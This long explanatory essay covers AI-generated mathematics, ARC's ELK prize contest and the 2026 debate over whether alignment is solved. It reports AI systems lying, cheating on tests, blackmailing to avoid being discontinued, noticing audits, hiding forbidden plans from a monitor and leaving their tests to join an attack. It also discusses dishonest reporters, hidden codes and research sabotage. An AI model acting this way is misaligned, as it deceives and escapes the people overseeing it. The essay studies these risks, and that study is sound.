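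OpenAI had also earned some of this attention. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it had published a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in May 2026, and other researchers then built on it. Each of the ten further results announced there came with a proof that a computer could check. A mathematician who knew this record had good reason to expect more from the next batch than from an unknown person's email. Mathematicians also already cared about these problems, so nobody had to persuade them that a solution would matter.

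A year earlier, a manager's position at OpenAI had got a false claim noticed, but one person with the relevant knowledge was enough to refute it. In October 2025 the manager, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, immediately called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". GPT-5 had found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Weil deleted the post.

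Mathematicians disagreed sharply about the 722 manuscripts. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the new result related to the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal". Woit (2026), in *Slopocalypse*, called the release a disorganised mess and said that some of the proofs were wrong. Both could be right, since a collection this large can contain a historic theorem as well as many bad manuscripts.

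### What a formal proof leaves to trust

Infobae reported that about 42 percent of the manuscripts' main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. The result of that check doesn't depend on who the author is. For the other results, readers had to examine the argument themselves or rely on OpenAI.

One day after releasing a set of mathematics manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because one argument contained a sign error, which also invalidated a construction in two papers that depended on it. It revised fourteen others. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts that had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number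 theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been checked in Lean.

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author says it means. For example, it would accept a proof that every prime number divisible by 4 is a perfect square, which is true only because no prime number is divisible by 4. If someone announced this as a discovery about primes, a person would have to read the definitions to see that it was empty. Reading them usually takes much less time than checking the proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

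This problem came up with OpenAI's most famous result, its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thought the code probably contains a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models may have found two proofs. So even if the code is correct, the paper that was supposed to explain it may not be.

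A human author normally also vouches for the argument. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by AGMAI, a group of nine mathematicians that advises AI companies on publishing such work, sets out the usual rule that authors should understand their argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. When a famous mathematician puts their name on a paper, readers can therefore expect that somebody competent has followed every step and would be embarrassed by a mistake. They have less assurance when OpenAI puts its name on a proof, because a company can publish one that none of its staff has fully understood. OpenAI consulted AGMAI about the release, but the group did not endorse the results, and it had asked AI companies to stop testing unreleased models on advanced problems.

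Later that month, OpenAI relied much more heavily on reputation. On 26 October it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, decided what to do with it. Until they release it, outsiders can judge the claim only by OpenAI's record and the committee's standing, just as people judged logical induction in 2017 by an anonymous reviewer's reputation.

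In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding it. That seems right for mathematics, and alignment would need even more human judgement. A theorem that an AI will never cause harm is only as good as its definition of harm and its description of the world the AI acts in.

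Formal proof could still help someone in Landry's position a lot. If he or Ellen wrote the argument in Lean, anyone could confirm that the conclusion followed from the premises, and nobody would have to guess from its style whether it was crankery. Readers couldn't use Lean to check whether a capable AI could contain its side effects, because that is a claim about the world and would have to be a premise. But the premise would be a few lines long, and a reader who had never heard of Landry could dispute it immediately.

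## The ELK prize: an open contest judged by counterexamples

People on AI safety forums disagree about whether readers there judge ideas or the people who propose them. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the community was unusually free of elitism. The commenter argued that if someone posts a good idea, somebody very influential will probably read it, and people are quite likely to act on it.

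Another commenter replied that the idea usually has to fit premises the community already accepts, such as instrumental convergence, and that founders like Yudkowsky get extra deference. Someone else recalled the joke that disagreeing with Yudkowsky is LessWrong's favourite activity. A Google DeepMind researcher, who had learned little from repeating standard answers to the usual objections, defended the shared premises as a way to save time. By the end, the critic had softened the complaint to very mild elitism and told the researcher it was an honour to talk to them.

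Others were more worried. One feared a loop in which research counts as good if high-ranking researchers approve of it, and people rise in rank by doing such research and sharing those researchers' beliefs. Another thought people could gain a lot of status by publishing quickly and claiming large contributions, but conceded that most people who consider AI safety the most important problem in the world wouldn't publish just to advance their careers.

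Some of the complaints were about money and jobs. A commenter who had talked to funders said that funders mostly relied on superficial markers and rarely went into technical detail. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of technical grantmakers had limited its grants. Such a shortage would make superficial markers tempting, but he didn't say his team used them. He had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Someone who had accused the field's programmes of recruiting people who looked good on paper later decided that this happened less than they had thought. Organisations took on unusual people without impressive records but didn't advertise this well.

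The evidence so far is impression and anecdote. One of the worried commenters suggested holding more competitions in which assessors compare anonymised proposals point by point. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, had already run a competition with some of these features in early 2022.

### A diamond and a camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of locks, traps and sensors. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second network learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI chooses the plan whose video gets the highest predicted rating.

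Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a robber put a screen in front of the camera, play a film of the diamond on it and steal the real one. The predicted video would appear to show the diamond in place. But the predictor must represent the screen somehow, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. In that sense the AI knows about the theft, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting it to report what it knows.

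The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in English. Engineers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that it stayed honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters this training might produce: a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor represents, and a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Here are their answers when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

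| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a screen playing a film | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two cases reliably, and both reporters get those right, so their scores in training are identical. Including the third case would make things worse, because people would label it "yes" and the human simulator would score higher.

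### Builder and breaker

ARC approaches this problem as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a situation in which the strategy could produce a dishonest reporter. The situation can be unlikely, but it must be consistent. The breaker must also show that the AI understood the question, that its answer was plainly wrong, and that it had the information to answer correctly. The builder can then argue that the situation is impossible or propose a better strategy.

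Suppose the builder asks one person to operate the vault and try to fool a second person, the observer, then uses the operator's answers as labels. The camera's software has a hundred flaws, and the operator exploits number 9. The observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90, and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong in training, while a direct translator gets it right.

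The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful observer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter also passes the new training, but it will still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. The builder offers to give people AI assistants to help them learn the physics. The breaker answers that training a network to make good predictions may take much less computing power than teaching people everything the network has learned. For any given amount of computing power, the AI could then know things that people and their assistants don't.

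Christiano and colleagues insisted that a strategy work even in the worst case because they feared that one which worked on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also thought they could test ideas faster with simple imaginary cases than by waiting for experiments. Judging proposals by counterexample also has a social advantage. It lets a beginner refute a professor's strategy with one good counterexample, and it turns vague proposals into the kind of claim Yudkowsky had asked newcomers for.

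The rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* suited newcomers unusually well. They didn't mention credentials. ARC offered $5,000 for any strategy that survived every counterexample it had published so far, and up to $50,000 for one that was new to ARC and either looked promising or took a new idea to defeat. An entry that didn't work could still win if ARC had to think of something new to defeat it. ARC also listed nine features of the hardest situations, so entrants knew what a reader would check. It encouraged people to ask "dumb questions" and offered quick verdicts on rough outlines if time allowed.

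### A robber with a very fast screen

Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest prize ARC paid, for the idea of requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a robber makes ten attempts on the diamond and each time puts up the screen twice as fast as before. If the first takes one second, the ninth takes about 0.004 seconds and the tenth about 0.002. A camera that takes 300 frames a second catches the screen going up on the ninth attempt, but on the tenth the screen can go up entirely between two frames.

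The two robberies are almost the same event. A direct translator reports that the diamond is gone both times. A human simulator reports that it is gone after the ninth attempt and safe after the tenth, because that is what a person watching the video would think. So engineers could look for pairs of situations in which the predictor's internal states are very similar, and penalise a reporter whose answers differ a lot between them. Here, that would penalise the human simulator but not the direct translator.

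In ARC's counterexample, the predictor stores information about the world as a list of sentences. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "The diamond is not on the pedestal" differ by one short word, so the two internal states could be very close even though the diamond is on the pedestal in only one of them. If the screen is showing its film in both cases, a person would see the same video and give the same answer.

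| Similar internal states | Direct translator | Human simulator | Who pays the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth and tenth robberies | No, no | No, yes | Human simulator |
| Film playing, diamond "is" or "is not" on the pedestal | Yes, no | Yes, yes | Direct translator |

In a predictor full of sentences like these, the penalty would push training towards the dishonest reporter.

A builder might respond by training the predictor to store information more smoothly, for instance so that small changes in its internal state lead to small changes in what happens next. ARC doubted this would be enough, because small changes in the world can have large effects. A slightly harder push, for example, can send a ball over a ledge instead of leaving it on top. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoided such problems, though it didn't claim to have proved that none exists.

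The exchange left the next person with the problem of finding a measure of similarity between situations that doesn't depend on how the predictor represents them.

### Who won

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in January and February 2022, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize, and the average prize was roughly $7,800.

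The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the winners' names but no information about their careers. Some already had standing in the community. Victoria Krakovna worked at DeepMind and Abram Demski at MIRI. Ramana Kumar, who shared an entry with Krakovna, had co-written the paper on self-checking software that impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016. Another winner was Carl Shulman, who won the bet about MIRI's second grant. Christiano and colleagues had thanked Shulman and Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, for comments on the report that set out the problem. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* notes that Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000 if he hadn't sat on ARC's board.

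Most forum readers in 2022 wouldn't have recognized many of the other names on the list, so people without much standing probably did win. It's impossible to say whether they had to write better proposals to win. ARC didn't name the people who won nothing, so outsiders can't compare success rates.

The judges did not follow the suggestion to anonymise proposals. Entrants shared a document with ARC by email, and the rules had no step for hiding names. Knowing the names mattered less when a published counterexample clearly defeated an entry, but many decisions were less clear, and ARC admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls".

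ARC credited 16 people or teams with versions of the most popular idea, which was to reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task. The theory was that the truth is more useful than a guess about human beliefs. In the simplest counterexample, the reporter uses a code, phrasing a false answer in either of two ways to pass one hidden bit to the second AI with every reply. A hundred replies would carry a hundred bits, which might be very useful without having anything to do with the diamond.

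ARC thought such codes would nearly always be available, and gave entries that they defeated only an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked the simple codes by limiting the wording of answers and checking them for consistency. The breaker then had to assume that the information could be hidden in the reporter's choice among several consistent stories about the world. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so those entries won prizes. The distinction is reasonable, but somebody had to decide which side of it each entry fell on, and at least $4,000 depended on the answer. A judge's opinion of the author could affect a decision like that without anyone noticing, though there is no evidence that it did.

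Sixteen entrants proposed versions of the same idea, so the field would have lost little if a reader had ignored one of them for being obscure. ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge, and that most of them explored approaches it had already considered. But this is weaker evidence than it seems that ignoring obscure people does little harm, since everyone had read the same report and been steered towards the same ideas. The contest can't show how many people would independently think of an approach that no prominent researcher had already described.

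Credit for an idea sometimes went to a less prominent contributor. ARC had given David Dalrymple $5,000 for a proposal that predated the contest. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have the idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He divided the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he joins first, because his comment alone wouldn't have won, and half the value if he joins second. The average is a quarter, so Dalrymple suggested that ARC give Viteri 25 percent of the prize, and he believed it did. Viteri later won $10,000 for his own proposal. Merton's laureates had described the opposite pattern, in which credit went to people who already had prizes.

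### Who gets to set the problem

Unknown people could enter the contest, but it would have been hard to run without an established reputation. People are more willing to spend weeks on someone else's puzzle when they trust that it's important and expect the judges' approval to matter. Christiano had worked on alignment for about ten years and was well known for it. Five months after entries closed, Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* introduced ARC to a general audience by mentioning "familiar names like Paul Christiano".

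Christiano's reputation alone can't explain the turnout. He had also helped run an earlier AI Alignment Prize, and *ai alignment prize winners and next round link* records just over 40 entries in its first round, in which six winners shared $15,000. The ELK prize drew nearly five times as many. It offered far more money and posed a much more specific problem, and more people were interested in alignment by then.

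One entrant later recalled weekend retreats about ELK and people in Berkeley trading strategies over lunch and dinner. This entrant invited a friend to Berkeley to work on the problem, and the friend ended up with a research position at Anthropic. So the contest probably helped some newcomers enter the field. But somebody working alone in another country had only the written rules and ARC's email address, and missed the conversations in which people in Berkeley could learn that their ideas were flawed.

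The contest also excluded anyone who rejected the problem. Forrest Landry, for example, had nothing he could enter, because he thinks no method can keep advanced AI safe for good. The complaint that the critic on Arbital, probably Christiano, had made about MIRI's list of subproblems also applies to ELK in a milder form. Almost any approach would benefit from an AI that reports what it knows, but ARC's version of the problem assumes that people will build AI which searches for plans they can't understand. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that people could avoid the danger by not building such systems, but expected competition to make somebody build them anyway.

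### Ruling out methods that might work

A drawback of the worst-case standard is that it doesn't distinguish strategies that would usually work from ones that rarely would. Suppose one training strategy would produce an honest reporter in 95 percent of the ways a predictor might work, and another in 5 percent. A breaker can defeat either with a single counterexample, so they would look equally bad in the contest. An engineer who had to deploy a system next year would care a great deal about the difference. The entrant who remembered the retreats thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they would reduce the chance of disaster.

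Some of the entries might appeal to an engineer. Several people suggested adding cameras or making them harder to tamper with. Others proposed training a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors, so that an honest reporter would need only a small update each time. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers hope for something like this. Its counterexample was a predictor that develops a second, completely different way of modelling the world. Translating the new way honestly might require a large update, while imitating a human might require only a small one. The breaker could use this counterexample without knowing whether real predictors would develop like that. Nobody does know, and a practical engineer would want to find out.

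ARC warned that failing to win a prize was not a reliable sign of a proposal's value, and Christiano and colleagues thought even some of the simplest approaches could play a part in practical work on current systems. Anyone who read the list of winners as a ranking of the best ideas in alignment would have misunderstood what the judges were measuring. The proposals themselves might have corrected that impression, but ARC published only summaries of the main families and left entrants to post their own, so anyone who wanted to read the proposals after the first round would have had to search for them one at a time.

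### ELK in 2026

None of the 197 proposals solved the problem. Christiano and colleagues had been optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either solving it or understanding clearly why it is hard. The Alignment Research Center next published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason not to. At the time, it considered this work central to its approach to ELK. Other groups also worked on the problem. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes it as seeming to capture a core difficulty in alignment. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) reports training language models to give wrong answers in certain contexts, then testing whether the right answers could be recovered from the models' internal activity.

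The clearest account of where the problem stands is a proof. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, began by separating truth from honesty. An answer is true if it matches the world. It is honest if it is the most probable answer by the AI's own lights. In symbols, an answer *y* is honest if, for every other possible answer *y′*,

P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the AI observes),

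where the probabilities come from the AI's own model of the world. An AI that thinks a program is 70 percent likely to contain a bug is honest if it reports a bug, even if there turns out not to be one.

Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty, and an AI learns from the labels. The engineer always misses one kind of bug, which 10 of the programs contain. An AI that reports every bug it finds will agree with at most 990 labels, while one that predicts the engineer's opinion can agree with all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues proved that when an AI can learn to predict an evaluator's mistakes, every AI that does as well as possible under that evaluator's feedback will be dishonest.

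They also proved that perfect labels don't solve the problem. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on harder programs later, both AIs score 1,000 out of 1,000. A training method that doesn't favor one of two equally capable AIs may produce either. The first two rows of the diamond table show the same difficulty, but the proof covers a whole class of training methods instead of one at a time. According to Friedl and colleagues, the difficulty also applies to systems without goals, such as Bengio's Scientist AI.

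Friedl and colleagues showed that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest AI unless something else about the training method favours honesty. Their theorem is narrower than the paper's title, since it leaves open whether an honest AI is possible and whether ordinary training is likely to produce one. They also assumed that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the mismatch on which ARC based its counterexamples, and they offered no solution.

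Their result does support ARC's suspicion, stated in the contest rules, that a solution would probably have to "open up the black box" and use the AI's internal structure. Marks has since worked on such methods. In 2025 he and others published research on activation oracles, language models trained to explain the internal activity of other models. An activation oracle is a sort of reporter, so the breaker can ask whether it is translating what the other model represents or giving the explanation its trainers would expect.

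## The 2026 argument over whether alignment is nearly solved

In late 2025, several alignment researchers began to say that alignment was going much better than they had expected. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, made the boldest claim. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), he argued that "intent-alignment is basically happening", meaning that AI systems increasingly do what their developers intend. He wanted people to keep watching for trouble, but thought "the tools we have now will probably suffice". That December he quit his AI safety job. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control.

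Unlike Hinton and Bengio, the optimists weren't proposing a new idea. They claimed that the existing methods were working.

### Solved, solvable or good enough for now

Jan Leike, who led the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, was more careful. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", and people can still fail to solve a solvable problem in time. Separately, Leike thought that existing methods could manage current models. By Carlsmith's definition, nobody could have solved the problem yet, because nobody had built a superintelligent agent.

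In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, Transformer reported. The lower estimate holds even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. He found current models more aligned than he had expected, and was hopeful about using AI to oversee stronger AI. But his estimate still implies at least a 1 in 20 chance of extinction, which is far from a claim that the problem is solved.

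*(Somewhat) More Optimistic*, an essay on a Simon Fraser University website, cites work at Redwood Research and "even David Dalrymple's tweet" as reasons for hope. The tweet offers a new number but gives readers little to check, so its effect must come mostly from who Dalrymple is, and perhaps from how worried he used to be.

Others thought alignment was improving, but too slowly. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models were also better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compared the work with building steam engines and with the Apollo programme, gave a guess that it was 10 to 20 percent done, and said it was unlikely to be finished in time.

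Even if alignment is solvable, whether people solve it also depends on how hard they try. In December 2025, according to Transformer, Stuart Russell said safe AI was possible but companies wouldn't build it without regulation, since they "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, thought international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent.

 

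### What the optimists had seen

Language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing. This stage, called pretraining, also teaches them a good deal about human values. Engineers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to make it better at tasks such as programming. Leike had worried that this later training would produce models that pursued their own goals and deceived people about them.

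Early in 2025 he had reason to worry, because OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, and most of the models he discussed would blackmail people in experiments to avoid being discontinued. He wrote his colleagues a memo about this, which he later said "didn't age well". Anthropic measures alignment mainly with automated audits, in which one AI tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. The Claude models released that September and November did much better than those released in May. Fairly simple additions to the training data and rewards had cut behaviour like blackmail to "essentially 0" in Anthropic's tests.

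A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being audited. Leike reported that Anthropic had found and removed a data set that made Claude Opus 4.5 especially likely to notice tests. The model then noticed them less often and behaved better, so he thought this problem was fairly minor. Outsiders can't repeat the check, because they can't retrain Opus 4.5 with that data set removed.

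Garriga-Alonso relied more on published experiments. In one, researchers penalised a model for lies caught by a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. The model's rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 percent. It could have learned to fool the probe instead, but apparently it didn't.

Some readers tested Garriga-Alonso's claims about current models. One commenter replied, "My models lie to me every day," and shared a conversation in which ChatGPT had invented quotations from a scanned document. Garriga-Alonso tried the same prompt on the same file. ChatGPT gave him a real quotation, then said it couldn't read the file, so he concluded that it had quoted from memory. He called this a reliability problem, but said it changed his mind a little. Another commenter cited Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 percent of the time, even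 when it was told to report that a task was impossible.

Garriga-Alonso later edited a footnote about insider trading to call it "naive, perhaps like the rest of the post". He didn't say which of his arguments he now doubted, so the edit falls short of a retraction.

### Where Leike and Hubinger disagree

Evan Hubinger led the team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) thanked Leike for his comments. The two men had the same employer and similar seniority, so these factors don't explain why Leike sounds hopeful and Hubinger sounds worried.

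The titles of Hubinger's and Leike's pieces exaggerate their disagreement. Hubinger thought most current models were "pretty well aligned", and Leike called overseeing AI that people can't understand "an unsolved problem". Leike wrote, and Hubinger agreed, that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read a model's output and see what was wrong with it.

Leike and Hubinger disagree about what the success of 2025 implies for reinforcement learning. Leike saw solid evidence that Anthropic could manage misbehaviour while expanding this kind of training. Hubinger thought the most dangerous form of it had hardly begun. If a company trained an AI to run a business profitably for years, the AI would earn more by gathering money and influence and avoiding being replaced, so training would reward those habits. Enough of this training might produce an agent with lasting goals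 of its own. That agent would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed its goals, and there would be no misbehaviour for training to correct.

In early 2024 Hubinger had given this sequence a 20–25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and he still considered it the most worrying possibility. He had cut his estimate for pretraining alone from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent. If companies train models on very long tasks and researchers find no hidden goals in those models, Hubinger should worry less.

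They also differ over how safely people can hand the research to AI. Leike wants to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to work out how to align superintelligence. He expects people to be able to check its work, since it would be in their own field. Hubinger supports the plan but thinks researchers may have to solve some of the hard problems first to make such a model trustworthy. In the comments, he warned that a misaligned model could sabotage research just by flipping the sign on some experiments, which takes so little thought that the model's written reasoning might not reveal it.

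Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argued that even without sabotage, automated researchers could produce convincing results containing errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, leading developers to believe wrongly that the next model was safe. A commenter under Leike's essay added that human science works partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model are likely to make the same ones. Leike had admitted that his team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", where nobody can easily score the answer. He hoped to compensate by having models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results, but if the copies share a blind spot, replication might not reveal their mistakes.

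### Whether each model can align the next

In a long reply under Hubinger's essay, Garriga-Alonso said he expected something like Christiano's iterated amplification to work, with each model helping people align a slightly smarter successor. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but argued that AI capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening.

A commenter who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, pointed out that the index rises in a straight line. The length of the tasks that AI can complete grows exponentially, but its logarithm also rises in a straight line. So the size of the gap between an older model and a newer one depends on the unit, and neither graph measures how often the older model would miss the newer one's faults.

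That rate matters a lot. Suppose people hand over from one model to the next seven times. If each handover has a 1 percent chance of failing, all seven succeed 93 percent of the time. If the chance starts at 1 percent and doubles at each handover, all seven succeed only 18 percent of the time.

Garriga-Alonso cited an experiment in which people and an AI assistant did better together than either alone. Someone who had worked on a follow-up replied that people and the AI models of 2022 were good at different things. In one transcript, the person noticed that the passage the AI quoted to support its answer supported a different one. People would lose that advantage over an AI that read more carefully than they did.

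### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of Leike's plan in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to fix it in a small open model.

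Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code because the agents were not allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, looked at the other agents' findings and tried again.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

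share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Chen and colleagues combined three to five of these shares with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40 percent, compared with 57 percent under an ordinary average. A method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

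The agents made substantial progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage. But unlike the agents, the human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues did not treat the result as "a direct comparison".

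The agents also had about 150 scored attempts, which makes the best one look better than it is. If 150 methods each truly closed 50 percent of the gap and noise typically moved a score by 5 points, the highest score would average about 63. With only four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, it would average about 55.

Anthropic publicised a starker contrast, in which automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20 percent. But the human figure is the average of six proposals, while the automated figure is based on only the best method from each run. Anthropic repeated the caveat about the comparison and also said that Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human one, which would mean that the best human idea closed roughly 60 to 70 percent of the gap. The blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably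 Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which is bolder than the paper's title because it omits the qualifier "well-characterized".

That missing qualification matters because the agents need a benchmark to measure whether a fix works. Chen and colleagues gave eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, but did not attempt it. Hubinger already expected people to manage faults they can easily detect, so success on ten of them should barely change his mind. The study also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a question that bears directly on his disagreement with Leike.

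In a smaller trial, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes each model can align the next, but the two models were close in ability, the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit used for the final score.

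Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of those agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck, and a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The researchers found the cheating partly by reading the agents' reasoning, and they noted that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A model that hid its cheating better might have produced a lower count.

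### The summer of 2026

In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had gone outside their tests in July and joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how an evaluation was scoring them. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

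These events count against Garriga-Alonso's view that models were getting better at following their developers' intentions. They fit somewhat better with his other argument, that people can fail many times and learn from it, since OpenAI held the model back. They provide little evidence about Hubinger's main worry, models that hide their failures, because people discovered these ones.

### How far to trust insiders

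Leike and Hubinger can examine models and training data that outsiders never see, but they also work for a company that sells those models. A warning from an employee in this position deserves more weight than reassurance, because the employee has a reason not to give a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the employee would say alignment is going well 90 percent of the time if it is and 60 percent of the time if it isn't, and would otherwise say it is going badly. A listener who starts at even odds should become 60 percent confident that things are going well after hearing the good news, but 80 percent confident that they are going badly after hearing the bad news.

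It can be hard to tell whether a statement goes against the writer's interest. Hubinger's warning could hurt Anthropic's sales, but it also makes his own work seem more important. Garriga-Alonso wrote that people across the field have an incentive to make the problem they work on seem bigger. The most useful admissions may therefore be those that weaken the writer's own argument, such as Leike's about the lack of progress on fuzzy tasks, or Hubinger's that current models are well aligned.

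Inside access also helps with some claims much more than others. Leike is well placed to know what happened when Anthropic removed a data set from Opus 4.5's training, but he has no such advantage in predicting how a superintelligent model would behave. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, so outsiders can check some of their results without trusting Anthropic.

People can also show sincerity by giving something up. Garriga-Alonso left his job because he thought the danger was largely under control. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Both were probably sincere, but they can't both be right about the danger. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post became far more explosive once Hubinger responded in public.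 Hubinger's detailed essay on why alignment might be hard had already been online for ten months.
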